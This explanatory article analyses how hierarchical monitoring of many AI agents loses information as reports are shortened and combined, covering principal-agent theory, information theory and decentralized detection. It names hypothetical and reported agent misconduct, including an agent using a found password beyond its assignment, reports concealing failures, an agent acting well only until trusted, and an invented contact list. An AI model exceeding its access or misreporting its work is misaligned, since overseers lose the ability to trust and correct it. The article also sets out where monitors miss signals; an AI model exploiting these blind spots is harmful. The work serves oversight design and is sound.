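# Information loss in hierarchical supervision of AI agents

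## How supervision in layers works, and where information is dropped

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, works towards a goal by taking actions such as searching the web, editing files, running code or sending messages. When an organisation runs many agents at once, no person can read everything they do. In hierarchical supervision, other agents, monitoring programs and people read accounts of the work below them and pass shorter accounts upward. This makes a large volume of activity readable, but each shorter account leaves out something that the people at the top might have needed.

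### Agents, subagents and supervisors

Anthropic's engineering article *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into steps in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. An agent's record is the full log of its actions, tool results, messages and any visible reasoning.

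An agent can start other agents, called subagents, and give them parts of its task. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers, a subagent normally starts with a fresh conversation, and its tool calls and intermediate results stay in that conversation. Only its final message returns to the agent that started it, and that agent may summarise it again. A subagent can start subagents of its own, so one request can produce a tree of agents.

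That final message is one kind of report. A report is a label, score or text that gives a shortened account of one or more records. A supervisor is any agent, monitor or person that reads reports from below and sends its own report upward. The top overseer is the person or team that receives the last reports and can stop or change the system.

Agents that supervise other agents often also review their output or combine it into an answer. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) describes a Manager agent that reviews workers' output and can send it back. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) examines a system in which subagents work in parallel and a senior agent turns their reports into the final answer. Reports in such systems are mainly meant to deliver results, and the agents may not have been asked for a separate account of how they got them.

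### Why nobody reads everything

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes oversight as a problem of deciding which agents deserve scrutiny, because a human supervisor can follow only a limited amount of agent behaviour. A person or program has to summarise long sequences of decisions, and supervisors need rules for when to escalate a case, which means sending it to a higher layer for closer review.

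Even a trivia question can generate so many messages between agents that reading them becomes a burden. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026) describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take about half an hour.

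A language model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, counted in tokens, which are word fragments of roughly three quarters of an English word each. The model's recall becomes less accurate as the window fills. Anthropic attributes this partly to the architecture, in which every token can relate to every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs. The decline is gradual, and a larger window delays it but doesn't prevent it. Subagents reduce the amount of text a supervising agent has to read, because each may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of often 1,000 to 2,000.

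### An example with 1,000 agents

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a company runs 1,000 agents. Fifty supervisors watch 20 agents each, five higher-level supervisors watch ten of those supervisors each, and one human team sits at the top. Most organisations have nothing like this yet. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few deliberately connected agents. The main exception was coding tools that run worker agents in parallel.

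In this example, each agent takes 200 actions a day at 500 tokens each, or 100,000 tokens. A thousand agents produce 100 million tokens a day across 200,000 actions. At 250 words a minute, reading all of it would take 5,000 hours, so 625 people would each have to read for eight hours a day without breaks. Every agent and every supervisor sends one 1,000-token report a day to the level above.

| Layer | Number | Records beneath each one, per day | Reports each one reads, per day |
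|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1,000 | 100,000 tokens (its own) | none |
| First-layer supervisors | 50 | 2 million tokens | 20,000 tokens |
| Second-layer supervisors | 5 | 20 million tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| Human team | 1 | 100 million tokens | 5,000 tokens |

The team can read its 5,000 tokens over a cup of coffee. They amount to one token for every 40 actions.

Span is the number of agents or supervisors that report to one supervisor. In this example, each first-layer supervisor has a span of 20. Depth is the number of layers a signal passes through between an agent and the top overseer, which is two here. Resolution is the number of different situations a report can distinguish. If a first-layer supervisor sends only a yes-or-no flag for its whole group, the resolution is two, whatever happened among the 20 agents.

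Suppose 20 of the day's 200,000 actions are real problems. The base rate, which is how common real problems are before any flagging, is then 1 in 10,000. The hit rate is the share of real problems that a monitor flags, so a first layer that catches 16 of the 20 has a hit rate of 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. If that rate is 1%, the first layer would flag about 2,000 harmless actions along with the 16 real problems. Whether anyone finds the 16 depends on the review budget, which is the number of cases or amount of text that a layer can examine properly in a given time.

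### One suspicious action on its way up

One of the 1,000 agents is assigned to delete old test databases. It finds a password in a configuration file, uses it to open a customer database outside its assignment, reads a few entries and returns to its task. The human team would want to know about this, but the information can be lost at four points.

An agent's action may never enter the record. If the agent runs a script that logs in to a system, and the log holds only the script's name and that it finished without an error, the record doesn't show the login. Reid and colleagues list incomplete and fragmented records among the reasons investigators fail to trace an outcome to its cause. Supervisors can't recover the missing action from the reports they receive, because every report draws on the same record.

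The record may also contain the login, but the agent leaves it out of the report. The report has room for only one hundredth of the record, and the job was to delete databases, so the agent lists the deleted databases. This requires no bad intent. In its article, Anthropic warns that agents that condense their own history aggressively can lose "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points to research on a more troubling kind of omission, in which agents' reports conceal failures. A supervisor who sees only the report cannot tell whether the agent left something out by mistake or to hide it.

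Suppose the agent does mention the login. Its supervisor must fit 20 reports into one, and the form has a field for issues with the options "none", "minor" and "major". The supervisor enters "minor", as it also does for a task that finished late, so a reader of the form can't tell the two issues apart. Free text can be vague too. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* found in an experiment that reports from teams with a Manager were as long as those from flat teams but contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". The first drafts did not differ measurably, so the extra hedging came in during revision. This is only indirect evidence about supervision, because the reports were the teams' work product rather than accounts of agents' conduct.

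Finally, the recipient may get a clear sentence about the login and not use it. A second-layer supervisor might leave it out of its own report, or the human team might read it and do nothing. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* starts from this concern, since delegation helps only if the senior agent meets the obligations of its role, and early evidence that it does is weak.

An unrecorded action cannot be recovered. In the other cases the log still contains the login, and someone could find it by drilling down, which means going from a report back to the record behind it. But they would need a reason to drill down, and the sentence that would have given them one is missing or blurred. Selection, blurring and disuse can also recur at every layer, while recording happens only once, at the bottom.

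### Why the supervisor knows less than the supervised

Economists have long studied relationships in which one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, whose knowledge and conduct the principal cannot easily observe. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this theory to systems in which a supervising agent splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. It argues that some information relevant to the task does not reach the supervisor, for two reasons. Each agent has its own prompt, tools and retrieved documents, so it receives information that the supervisor does not automatically see. A fully informed supervisor would also have to process every tool call, document and reasoning trace of every agent, which would take too much computation.

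If checking the work takes a human principal longer than doing it, delegation no longer saves time. A model supervisor can run for longer, but if all agents have context windows of the same size, its window cannot hold the contents of all the others. In the example, one group's records for one day come to 2 million tokens, so a window of 1 million tokens would hold only half a day. Rauba and colleagues grant that the supervisor could read the records piece by piece, but answer that models lose information over long texts. Any text also omits some of what drove an action, because that lies in the model's internal computation, and the reasoning a model writes out may not match what it acted on.

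The theory separates hidden action, where the principal cannot see what the agent does after getting the job, from hidden information, where the agent knows something about itself that the principal does not. The borrowed password is an example of hidden action, and an agent that behaves well only until its operators trust it is an example of hidden information. Rauba and colleagues illustrate hidden action with a gold mine: hard work raises the chance of a big find from one third to two thirds, and the employer sees only what the miner finds. If the employer first thinks there is a one in two chance that the miner worked hard, a big find raises that estimate only to two thirds. A supervisor that sees only finished tasks is in much the same position.

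Unequal information can apparently do harm even when agents report truthfully and share the principal's aims, although Rauba and colleagues hold that it does no harm by itself under those conditions. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical travel assistant that accurately passes on a contractor's request for a flight to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport and the cabin class. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Both agents were honest and trying to help, but an agent with limited space has to guess what its reader will need, and it can guess wrong.

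Rauba and colleagues doubt that better technology could let supervisors see everything, partly because nobody can yet read a model's internal states reliably. Their stronger argument is that if full observation took no effort, there would be little reason to delegate.

### Why complete logs are not enough

Suppose the company fixes its logging so that every action is recorded, and the human team now has 1,000 complete logs. No single log contains all the context, reasoning and decisions, because these are spread across many agents and the handoffs between them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, calls this "distributed multi-agent state". The problem is separate from volume, since even a reviewer with unlimited time would have to piece together from several logs why the system did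 what it did.

Sometimes harm has no decisive step because it grew out of many individually reasonable actions. Reid and colleagues distinguish this case from records with gaps and from complete records in which the decisive step is hard to identify. Better record-keeping helps with the latter two, but when the cause is diffuse, an investigator can only attribute the outcome to the agents as a group.

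One example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. Every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The log of an agent that joined the search late would show it finding a plausible file in a shared folder and acting on it. A reader would have to compare that log with Sonnet's and o3's to see that the list was invented.

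Software can help with the joining. Anthropic's agent software keeps each subagent's transcript in a separate file and marks each subagent message with the call that started the subagent, so a program can rebuild the tree of who delegated to whom. The tree does not show which branch matters. Passi and Singh found that users often cannot work out from the available records why an agent relaxed a constraint, or why one agent's answer counted as authoritative. They ask builders for "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency, which again requires someone to select what to show.

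### What layering gives in return

The most obvious benefit of layers is that a person can read the result, since 5,000 tokens a day is manageable for one person and 100 million is not. Layers can also correct mistakes before they spread. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a healthcare system with tiers modelled on nurse, physician and specialist. The lower tiers absorbed up to 24% of individual agents' errors, and removing them reduced safety more than any other change the researchers tested.

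A supervisor can also notice patterns across agents. If 30 agents each use a password from a configuration file on the same day, each log shows one small irregularity, but a supervisor above 200 agents can see that the behavior is common, provided the reports still mention passwords. Reid and colleagues recommend search, clustering and summaries across many logs to find such patterns. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that monitoring patterns of decisions and interactions, without reading individual conversations, helped its engineers find the root causes of failures.

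The evidence on whether hierarchy improves the quality of the work is mixed. Anthropic found that a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test, though its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* found that flat teams wrote more useful reports than hierarchical teams, which used 51.5% more tokens. Neither experiment measured whether a person at the top would have learned about a misused password.

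## What a shortened report can no longer tell its reader

In the example with 1,000 agents, one agent logged in to a customer database with a password it had found, but its report listed only the test databases it had deleted. A very capable supervisor model could spend an hour checking that list for errors, comparing it with yesterday's and asking about an odd name, but it could not detect the login, because the report would be the same if the login had never happened.

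### Why more analysis doesn't bring it back

Information theory has a general result about this, the data processing inequality: no processing of a report can recover what the report left out. The result uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much someone learns about A, on average, by observing B. Let T be the fact the overseer cares about, such as whether the agent used the password. Let X be the agent's record and R its report. If R depends on T only through X, the three form a chain, T → X → R, and

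I(T; R) ≤ I(T; X).

A summary S that the supervisor writes from R alone extends the chain, so S can't contain more information about T than R does, or I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R). If half of all agents use such passwords, learning whether a particular agent did provides one bit of information. A report that would read the same either way contains no information about this, and neither does anything later written from that report alone.

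Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, applies the inequality to AI agents and adds a stronger result that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. Blackwell showed that an ideal decision maker does at least as well with the original evidence as with a report derived from it, whatever the decision and however serious the possible mistakes are.

Real supervisors differ from this ideal in two ways. A supervising model brings knowledge from its training, so, as Bara cautions, even a paraphrase can add something. The model might suspect a login because agents with this kind of task often log in somewhere, but it would suspect one just as much if the agent had never logged in. Real supervisors also have limited time, and a good summary can show them a pattern they would have missed in 100,000 tokens of log. The inequality limits what a report contains but doesn't determine how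 much of that a reader will take in.

In an experiment in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026), a language model assigned appointments to service providers using short reports from specialist agents. It got five of eight assignments right. A reviewer with the same reports and the proposed plan also got five right. Another reviewer, who could also open the specialists' records, got all eight right after opening an average of 2.25 records. Eight cases are few, but the researchers also calculated that the lowest expected error rate the reports allowed was 45%. The planner and the first reviewer had already reached that rate, so further thought about the same reports could not have improved their odds.

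### Sufficient for which question?

A report is sufficient for a question if a reader who has it would learn nothing more about the answer from the record. In symbols, I(T; X | R) = 0, where T is the answer, X is the record and R is the report. The data processing inequality becomes an equality exactly when this condition holds. Whether a report is sufficient depends on the question. An accurate list of deleted databases is sufficient for judging whether the agent finished its job, but it doesn't help the reader judge whether the agent stayed within its assignment.

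*When the Plan Changes* (2026) describes three constructed cases that produce the same summary. In each, several agents are working on a plan when its goal changes. The summary records whether the team succeeded (no), how many tasks it completed (zero) and how many agents acknowledged the change (one). In one case, an agent acknowledged the new goal but carried on with the old work. In another, an agent that had never heard of the change carried on with the old work. In the third, an agent tried a forbidden shortcut and a safeguard blocked it. An overseer would want to respond differently to a disobedient agent, a lost message and an attempted violation. The researchers built these cases by hand to prove that different failures can produce the same summary, so the cases don't show how often this happens in practice.

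Neither greater accuracy nor a rule about length solves this, because two reports can be equally accurate and equally short but give the coordinator different information. Ao and colleagues describe a service centre with twelve appointments and regular capacity for eleven, so it needs one outside provider. A specialist agent limited to one bit could accurately report either whether a particular provider is free or whether any provider is free. A yes about the particular provider can complete the plan at once, while a yes about any provider shows the coordinator which record to open.

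Often the best arrangement is to have some specialists answer the narrow question and others the broad one. In one calculation with 128 tasks and a shortage of 32 places, the coordinator had to open an average of 34.6 records when every specialist answered the narrow question and 32.0 when they all answered the broad one. When 44 answered the broad question and the rest the narrow one, the average fell to 24.1. This suggests that a company may waste some of the space in its agents' reports by giving them all the same form, although the calculation concerns planning and nobody has repeated it for oversight.

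Ao and colleagues assume that the designers know what kind of decision the reports must support. Oversight is harder in this respect, because an agent writing its daily report usually can't know what an investigator will want to ask next month.

### The reading budget

If length cost nothing, agents could simply pass everything on. But the number of reports times the length of each cannot exceed what the reader can take in:

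number of reports × tokens per report ≤ reading budget.

With a budget of 200,000 tokens, a supervisor can read 20 reports of 10,000 tokens or 200 reports of 1,000. If each agent produces 100,000 tokens of log a day, as in the earlier example, the longer reports are a tenth the length of the log and the shorter ones a hundredth. To cover all 1,000 agents directly, the supervisor could read only 200 tokens on each, or about 150 words on 200 actions. A person would need ten hours to read all 200,000 tokens.

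Organisation theorists knew about this problem long before language models. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described people as having bounded rationality, since limited attention and memory prevent anyone from weighing all the relevant information. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) directly compares these limits to the limited context windows of AI agents. It concludes that making a group of agents reliable depends more on designing who sees what information than on training the individual agents.

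A token budget is only a rough measure of information, because some writers fit more into a token than others. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) treats a summarising model as a noisy channel and estimates how much information about the source text gets through. Across five datasets, this estimate strongly predicted how well a second model could work from the summary. Summaries by a Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters were 4.6 times more concise than those by a version with 1.5 billion, and conveyed 5.5 times as much information per token.

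So a better summariser fits more information into the same space. But this measure covers the whole source text, and a single login adds almost nothing to the total, so a summary could score very well and still omit the one line an overseer needed.

### Probabilities, facts and questions

In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) separate three requirements for joint decisions by agents that hold different pieces of evidence. The message format must preserve the information the decision needs (sufficiency), the sender must pick out the relevant facts (selection), and the recipient must use them correctly (utilization). Chu and Shen tested all three on artificial tasks for which they could calculate the best possible answer.

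In the simplest example, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. Both types are equally likely, and the order has no influence on the delivery. When asked for the probability that the delivery matches the order, each agent correctly answers 50%, whatever it has seen. Someone who receives only these two answers still can't tell whether the delivery matches, but could tell if the agents had reported the connector types.

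Chu and Shen define the reporting loss as

I(Y; U | S, P*),

where Y is the correct answer, U is all the agents' private evidence, S is what every agent knows and P* is the list of their exact probabilities. It is the information about the answer that the evidence still holds for a reader who already has the probabilities. When it is zero, the probabilities are sufficient. In the connector example it is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is a unit of information, equal to about 1.44 bits). That is one bit, the entire content of a yes-or-no question.

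In a harder version, orders and products also had capacity and temperature ratings. A formula that combined the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that read the agents' facts was right in all 60. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations fit under the task's rules, so answering "no" every time would have scored about as well as the formula did. Better-calibrated agents would not have helped, because both Qwen models in the study already reported their probabilities exactly. The researchers then varied the reporting loss over nine settings of another task. For the larger Qwen model, the measured penalty stayed within 0.020 nats of the theoretical loss.

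Risk scores can fail in the same way. Suppose one agent's log shows which files are confidential, and a second agent's log shows which file it emailed to a supplier. Neither log alone is evidence of a leak, so both agents send an ordinary score.

Sometimes a reader needs little more than each agent's probability. In a monitoring task, three agents each had a separate sensor reading that was right 70% of the time, with independent errors, and all three saw the same inspection result. Adding the agents' log-odds and subtracting the inspection's log-odds twice gave the exact joint probability in all 32 possible cases. Without the subtraction, the inspection was counted three times, and the result was worse than a plain average. Whoever combined the probabilities still had to know what evidence the agents shared.

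A lookup task tested how well an agent could select what to send. One agent held a manual with 16 or 64 entries, the reader knew which entry mattered, and their messages could total at most 64 tokens. When the manual's holder sent as many entries as would fit without knowing the question, the reader answered 74 of 100 cases correctly, compared with all 100 when the holder heard the question first. The message sent without knowing the question contained the right entry in only 29 cases, so the reader gave at least 45 of the 74 correct answers without seeing that entry. When a model chose what to send, it sent fewer entries than would have fit, and the score fell to 66 for the smaller Qwen model and 69 for the larger.

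An agent writing its daily report is in the same position as the manual's holder. But the advantage of asking first depended on the format. A compact code shortened the whole 64-entry manual from 460 tokens in the original format to about 30, and the reader then answered every sampled case correctly without anyone asking first.

The compact code exposed the third problem, utilization. A manual of 1,024 entries still fitted into 256 tokens, and the reader received all of it, but the larger Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly with an allowance of 4,096 reasoning tokens. With 32,768 tokens and the same prompt, it answered all 25 correctly. A supervisor can therefore fail even with a complete report, and it needs part of its budget for reasoning. Asking first gave 25 of 25 on the same manuals with the smaller allowance, but took about eight times the total computation.

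These experiments used synthetic tasks, highly structured messages and mainly two fairly small Qwen models. In the fact-sharing tests, a program copied the chosen facts word for word, so communication was more accurate than it would be if agents wrote ordinary prose. The loss from reporting probabilities follows mathematically and should hold for any model. The benefit of asking first is less certain, because a third model, Google's Gemma, failed to pass on the question in 32 of 50 cases and did slightly worse with questions (35 correct) than without (37). Models sometimes answered confidently despite missing information. In 17 of the smaller Qwen model's 18 errors in the conversational formats, it had never received the question but still gave its answer with complete certainty.

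### Twenty weak signals

Labels can also lose information when the evidence is spread over many agents. Suppose a supervisor oversees 20 agents, and each agent's log contains one small irregularity, such as a copy of a file in an unusual folder. This irregularity is 1.5 times as likely if the agents are jointly misusing the system as if they are not, so its likelihood ratio is 1.5. A monitor checks each log separately and flags only those with a likelihood ratio of 10 or more, since a lower threshold would flag many harmless logs. It therefore labels all 20 agents "normal".

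Suppose also that coordinated misuse occurs in 1 of 1,000 such groups, so the odds are 1 to 999. A single irregularity raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.15%, which is hardly worth investigating. But the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so 20 independent irregularities have a combined ratio of 1.5^20, or about 3,300. Together they raise the odds to roughly 3.3 to 1 in favour of misuse, a probability of about 77%.

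The supervisor receives only 20 labels, which show that no single agent did anything blatant. Suppose an agent involved in coordinated misuse has a 5% chance of reaching the monitor's threshold on a given day, and a harmless agent has a 0.5% chance. A "normal" label is then slightly less likely under misuse (95% against 99.5%), a likelihood ratio of about 0.95. For 20 such labels, the combined ratio is about 0.4. A supervisor who reasons correctly from the labels would therefore lower the estimated probability of misuse from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,500, even though the logs together make misuse more likely than not.

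The labels carry so little information because "normal" covers every likelihood ratio below 10. An agent with nothing unusual in its log gets the same label as one just under the threshold. A third label, "slight irregularity", would solve the problem in this example, because the supervisor could count the cases and do the multiplication. The label would add about one token per agent and needn't raise an alarm.

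This calculation holds only if the irregularities are independent. If all 20 agents copied the file because of the same instruction, the supervisor has only one piece of evidence, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1.5 and the probability at 0.15%.

Bara proves that a reader cannot always tell from the reports alone whether they are independent or copied. Suppose the odds of a problem are even beforehand, and two reports that are each right 70% of the time both indicate one. The probability of a problem is then 70% if one report is a copy of the other, and 84.5% if they are independent. A reader who can't see where the reports came from has to give the same estimate in both cases, and will be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

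Bara also tested the consequences with a small language model that estimated a fictional company's revenue from a memo. With one report, a method that treats all reports as independent produced 95% intervals that contained the true figure 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, its intervals contained the true figure only 26% of the time. A program that grouped reports by similar wording didn't reveal the overlap, because its results changed greatly when the wording changed but barely changed when the number of real sources changed fourfold.

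Most real cases will lie between full independence and pure copying. For normally distributed errors, Bara gives a formula for converting a set of overlapping reports into an equivalent number of independent ones. At a correlation of 0.33, which the memos produced before allowing for errors that the model repeats, 20 reports are equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones. The combined likelihood ratio in the example would then be about 3, and the probability of misuse 0.3%. Since the same 20 irregularities can give a probability anywhere from 0.15% to 77%, a supervisor needs to know both how strong each one is and where it came from.

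### Inferences in place of evidence

A monitor that labels a log "normal" passes on an inference without the evidence behind it. In *Organizations*, March and Simon called this practice uncertainty absorption, in which people draw conclusions from what they have seen and then pass on "the inferences, instead of the evidence itself" (quoted in Hansen and Borch, 2021, *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*). Their example is an office that turns a stack of questionnaires into statistical tables. A reader can check whether the tables are consistent with each other and with other sources, but otherwise has to trust whoever did the editing and allow for that person's known biases.

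Hansen and Borch drew on 182 interviews in the finance industry, 45 of them with people who used machine learning in their work. The models these people used turned confusing market data into usable predictions, but often nobody could explain how, so the users had replaced uncertainty about the market with uncertainty about the model. A supervisor that relies on another model's labels does something similar.

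How much the next layer can reconsider depends on the form of the report. The table shows four ways of reporting the borrowed password.

| Form | Example | What the next layer can reconsider | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no flag | "No problem" | Which flagged cases to look at first | Where the threshold was and how close this case came |
| Severity scale | "Minor" | Which levels deserve attention, and whether many agents share one | What kind of issue it was |
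| Score | "Risk: 3%" | The threshold, and the combined weight of several scores if their sources are independent | What the score rests on, and whether other scores rest on the same thing |
| Text with facts | "Found a password in a configuration file, opened a customer database and read a few entries" | The judgement itself | That the writer left out nothing important |

A score is more informative than a severity scale for combining independent evidence, but it leaves out how good the underlying evidence was. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, separates uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about the quality of the evidence for it. An overseer should treat a 3% risk estimated from a complete log differently from one estimated from a log with half its entries missing, but the score is the same in both cases.

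*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score can also alert the next agent to a doubtful answer without giving it the alternatives it would need to revise that answer. A detailed text includes the alternatives, but it gets longer at each step, and every later agent has to process it. The paper's method passes on the candidate answers with numerical data from inside the model, which a small trained program updates as new evidence arrives. On question-answering tasks with two small models, this method gave more accurate final answers than four others in all eight settings and used the fewest tokens. A person can't read the internal data, though, so the method helps one model inform another but does little for a human overseer.

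Text can include the evidence itself, and one experiment suggests that this is the part to keep. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes subagents whose reports have three parts: the state of the work, a request for what should happen next, and tool results as evidence. When the researchers removed one part at a time, each removal lowered the success rate, and removing the evidence lowered it most. Without the tool results, the agent in charge could no longer judge whether a subagent's account was reliable. The researchers ran each version only twice and measured completed tasks, so the finding is little evidence about misconduct.

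A report may omit evidence even when it has room for it. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes search systems in which a lead agent sends subagents to look things up. In one case, a subagent failed to retrieve economic data from the World Bank's website and didn't mention the failure, so the lead agent kept sending requests that ran into the same obstacle. Instructing subagents to report such failures brought limited gains.

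The sentence about the password in the table is about 20 tokens long. If 200 agents each added one like it, the supervisor would have 4,000 more tokens to read, or 2% of a 200,000-token budget. The supervisor has room for these sentences, but it is difficult for each agent to pick the crucial fact out of 200 actions before anyone has asked about it.

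## How the depth and width of the hierarchy change what is detected

Even when an agent's report contains the crucial fact, the supervisors above it have to turn hundreds of reports into one decision. Engineers have studied this step since the early 1980s as decentralized detection. In the standard problem, many sensors each make an observation and send a short message, often a single bit, and a node at the root decides whether something is wrong. The root can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. For AI agents, the sensors are monitors that each read one agent's record, and the root is the top overseer.

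### Flat, chain and tree

In a flat arrangement, every sensor reports directly to the root. In a chain, each sensor combines its own observation with the message it received and sends a new message to the next sensor, and only the last sensor reports to the root. In a tree, groups of sensors report to supervisors, which report to higher supervisors, and so on up to the root.

If only the sensors at the bottom make observations, a tree can't detect problems better than a flat arrangement of the same sensors, because the root could do all the supervisors' combining itself. With independent sensors, the error in a flat arrangement falls exponentially as their number grows. In a chain it seems to fall more slowly than exponentially, as Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win (2008) explain in *Data Fusion Trees for Detection*. One reason is that a one-bit message doesn't include how much evidence supports it.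 A sensor near the end of the chain receives the same "problem" message whether 500 observations support it or only one, so it has no basis for deciding whether its own contrary observation should count. Agents that hand work along a line and forward only a verdict have the same difficulty.

### When a tree keeps up with the flat arrangement

Tay and colleagues studied how much a tree loses compared with a flat arrangement. They used the Neyman-Pearson criterion, which keeps the false-alarm rate below a fixed limit, say 1%, and then makes misses as rare as possible. With n sensors, the probability of a miss falls roughly as e^(−gn), where g is the error exponent (they write it with a minus sign). If each sensor is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not there is something to detect, g is about 1.76 in a flat arrangement. Once there are many sensors, each additional one divides the probability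 of a miss by about 5.8.

They proved that a tree can have the same exponent even if every supervisor passes on only one bit. For example, suppose two supervisors each have half the sensors. Each keeps its false-alarm rate below 0.5%, and the root raises an alarm if either supervisor does, so the overall rate stays below 1%. The root misses a problem only if both supervisors miss it. Each does so with a probability of about e^(−gn/2), and the product is about e^(−gn), as in the flat arrangement. With many supervisors, this rule would cause too many false alarms, so the general proof has each supervisor average the weight of evidence in the messages it receives and send a 1 if the average exceeds a carefully chosen threshold.

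The result requires independent observations that all follow the same distribution, and it has three further conditions:

- The number of layers stays below a fixed limit as the network grows.
- The share of nodes that are sensors at the bottom approaches 100%.
- The goal is to minimise misses at a fixed false-alarm rate.

The proof fails without the first condition. Tay and colleagues couldn't determine the best exponent for trees of unlimited height, but they suspect that the error can fall more slowly than exponentially, as it does in a chain.

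The third condition rules out a Bayesian criterion, which minimises the total probability of error and so requires false alarms, as well as misses, to become exponentially rarer. In the example with two supervisors, a false alarm from either one is enough to mislead the root, so only half the sensors protect against it. If the root instead requires an alarm from both supervisors, only half the sensors protect against a miss. Under either rule, the probability of error still falls exponentially, but more slowly than in the flat arrangement.

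How much the second condition matters depends on group size. For the same sensors, with all supervisors reporting directly to the root, the formula implies that each additional sensor divides the probability of a miss by about 5.1 with groups of 2, 4.0 with groups of 20 and 4.5 with groups of 100. The factor returns to 5.8 only as the groups grow without limit. In the company with 1,000 agents, 95% of the nodes are agents, and that share would never approach 100% if the company grew by adding more groups of 20.

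In practice this loss would hardly matter. If each sensor cuts the chance of a miss by a factor of four, a few dozen sensors make misses negligible. If 1,000 monitors all watched for the same event and made independent mistakes, nearly any sensible tree with a few layers would detect it reliably.

### Majority votes, layer by layer

Supervisors may not have carefully chosen thresholds. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2012), in *Error Probability Bounds for M-ary Relay Trees*, examined a simpler rule, in which every supervisor receives M one-bit messages and passes on the majority view. The span stays fixed, so more sensors mean more layers. If each message is wrong with probability α and M is 3, the supervisor is wrong when two or three of its messages are:

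α′ = α³ + 3α²(1 − α).

The next layer applies the same formula to α′. The comparison below is between the tree and a flat majority vote of the same sensors, when each sensor is wrong 10% of the time.

| Layers | Sensors | Error of the tree | Error of a flat majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.23% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.0016% | 0.000006% |

The tree does worse because fewer wrong sensors can make its result wrong. With nine sensors, a flat vote is wrong only if at least five sensors are wrong, but the tree can be wrong with four, if two of its groups have two wrong sensors each. With 27 sensors, the flat vote is wrong only if at least 14 are wrong, but eight can be enough in the tree. In general, ((M + 1)/2)^k badly placed errors can make the result wrong in a tree with k layers and an odd span M.

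The same number determines how fast the error falls. With N sensors, the logarithm of 1/error grows in proportion to N raised to the power log_M((M + 1)/2). This power is 0.63 for a span of 3, 0.73 for 9, 0.79 for 21 and 0.85 for 101. As the span grows, it approaches 1, the value for a flat vote. A wide, shallow tree therefore wastes less evidence than a narrow, deep one, though even with a span of 101 the error falls clearly more slowly than in a flat vote.

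Even spans do worse, because ties occur. If supervisors break ties by tossing a coin, a group of four is wrong exactly as often as a group of three, and a group of two is wrong as often as a single member. In *Error Probability Bounds for Balanced Binary Relay Trees*, Zhang, Pezeshki and colleagues (2011) reduced the error for pairs by having each supervisor use the rule that best fits the error rates of its inputs. The layers come to alternate between raising an alarm if either input does and raising one only if both do. Four sensors with 10% errors then produce 3.6% false alarms and 2.0% misses after two layers, and the power of N is 0.5.

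Missing reports do less damage than wrong ones. A companion paper, *Error Probability Bounds for Binary Relay Trees with Crummy Sensors*, by Zhang, Pezeshki and colleagues (2011), assumed that each sensor sometimes sends nothing. A supervisor of two has nothing to pass on only if both are silent, so a 10% failure rate becomes 1% after one layer and 0.01% after two. The error is larger at each step than with reliable sensors, but the power of N is still 0.5. The supervisors in this model know when a report is missing, but a supervisor wouldn't know that an agent had left a login out of a report that looks complete.

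### When only one agent holds the signal

All these results assume that every sensor observes the same event. When one agent uses a password it has found, only the monitor reading that agent's record can observe this. The other 999 monitors correctly report that nothing is wrong, so combining their reports with the one alarm no longer corrects errors.

A majority vote almost always deletes such an alarm. The supervisor of the agent's group receives one alarm and 19 reports of normal behaviour, so it passes on "normal". The alarm would survive only if at least ten other monitors in the group raised false alarms on the same day, which has a chance of about one in a quadrillion at a false-alarm rate of 1% per agent per day. Better monitors don't help, because the vote would delete even a perfectly reliable alarm.

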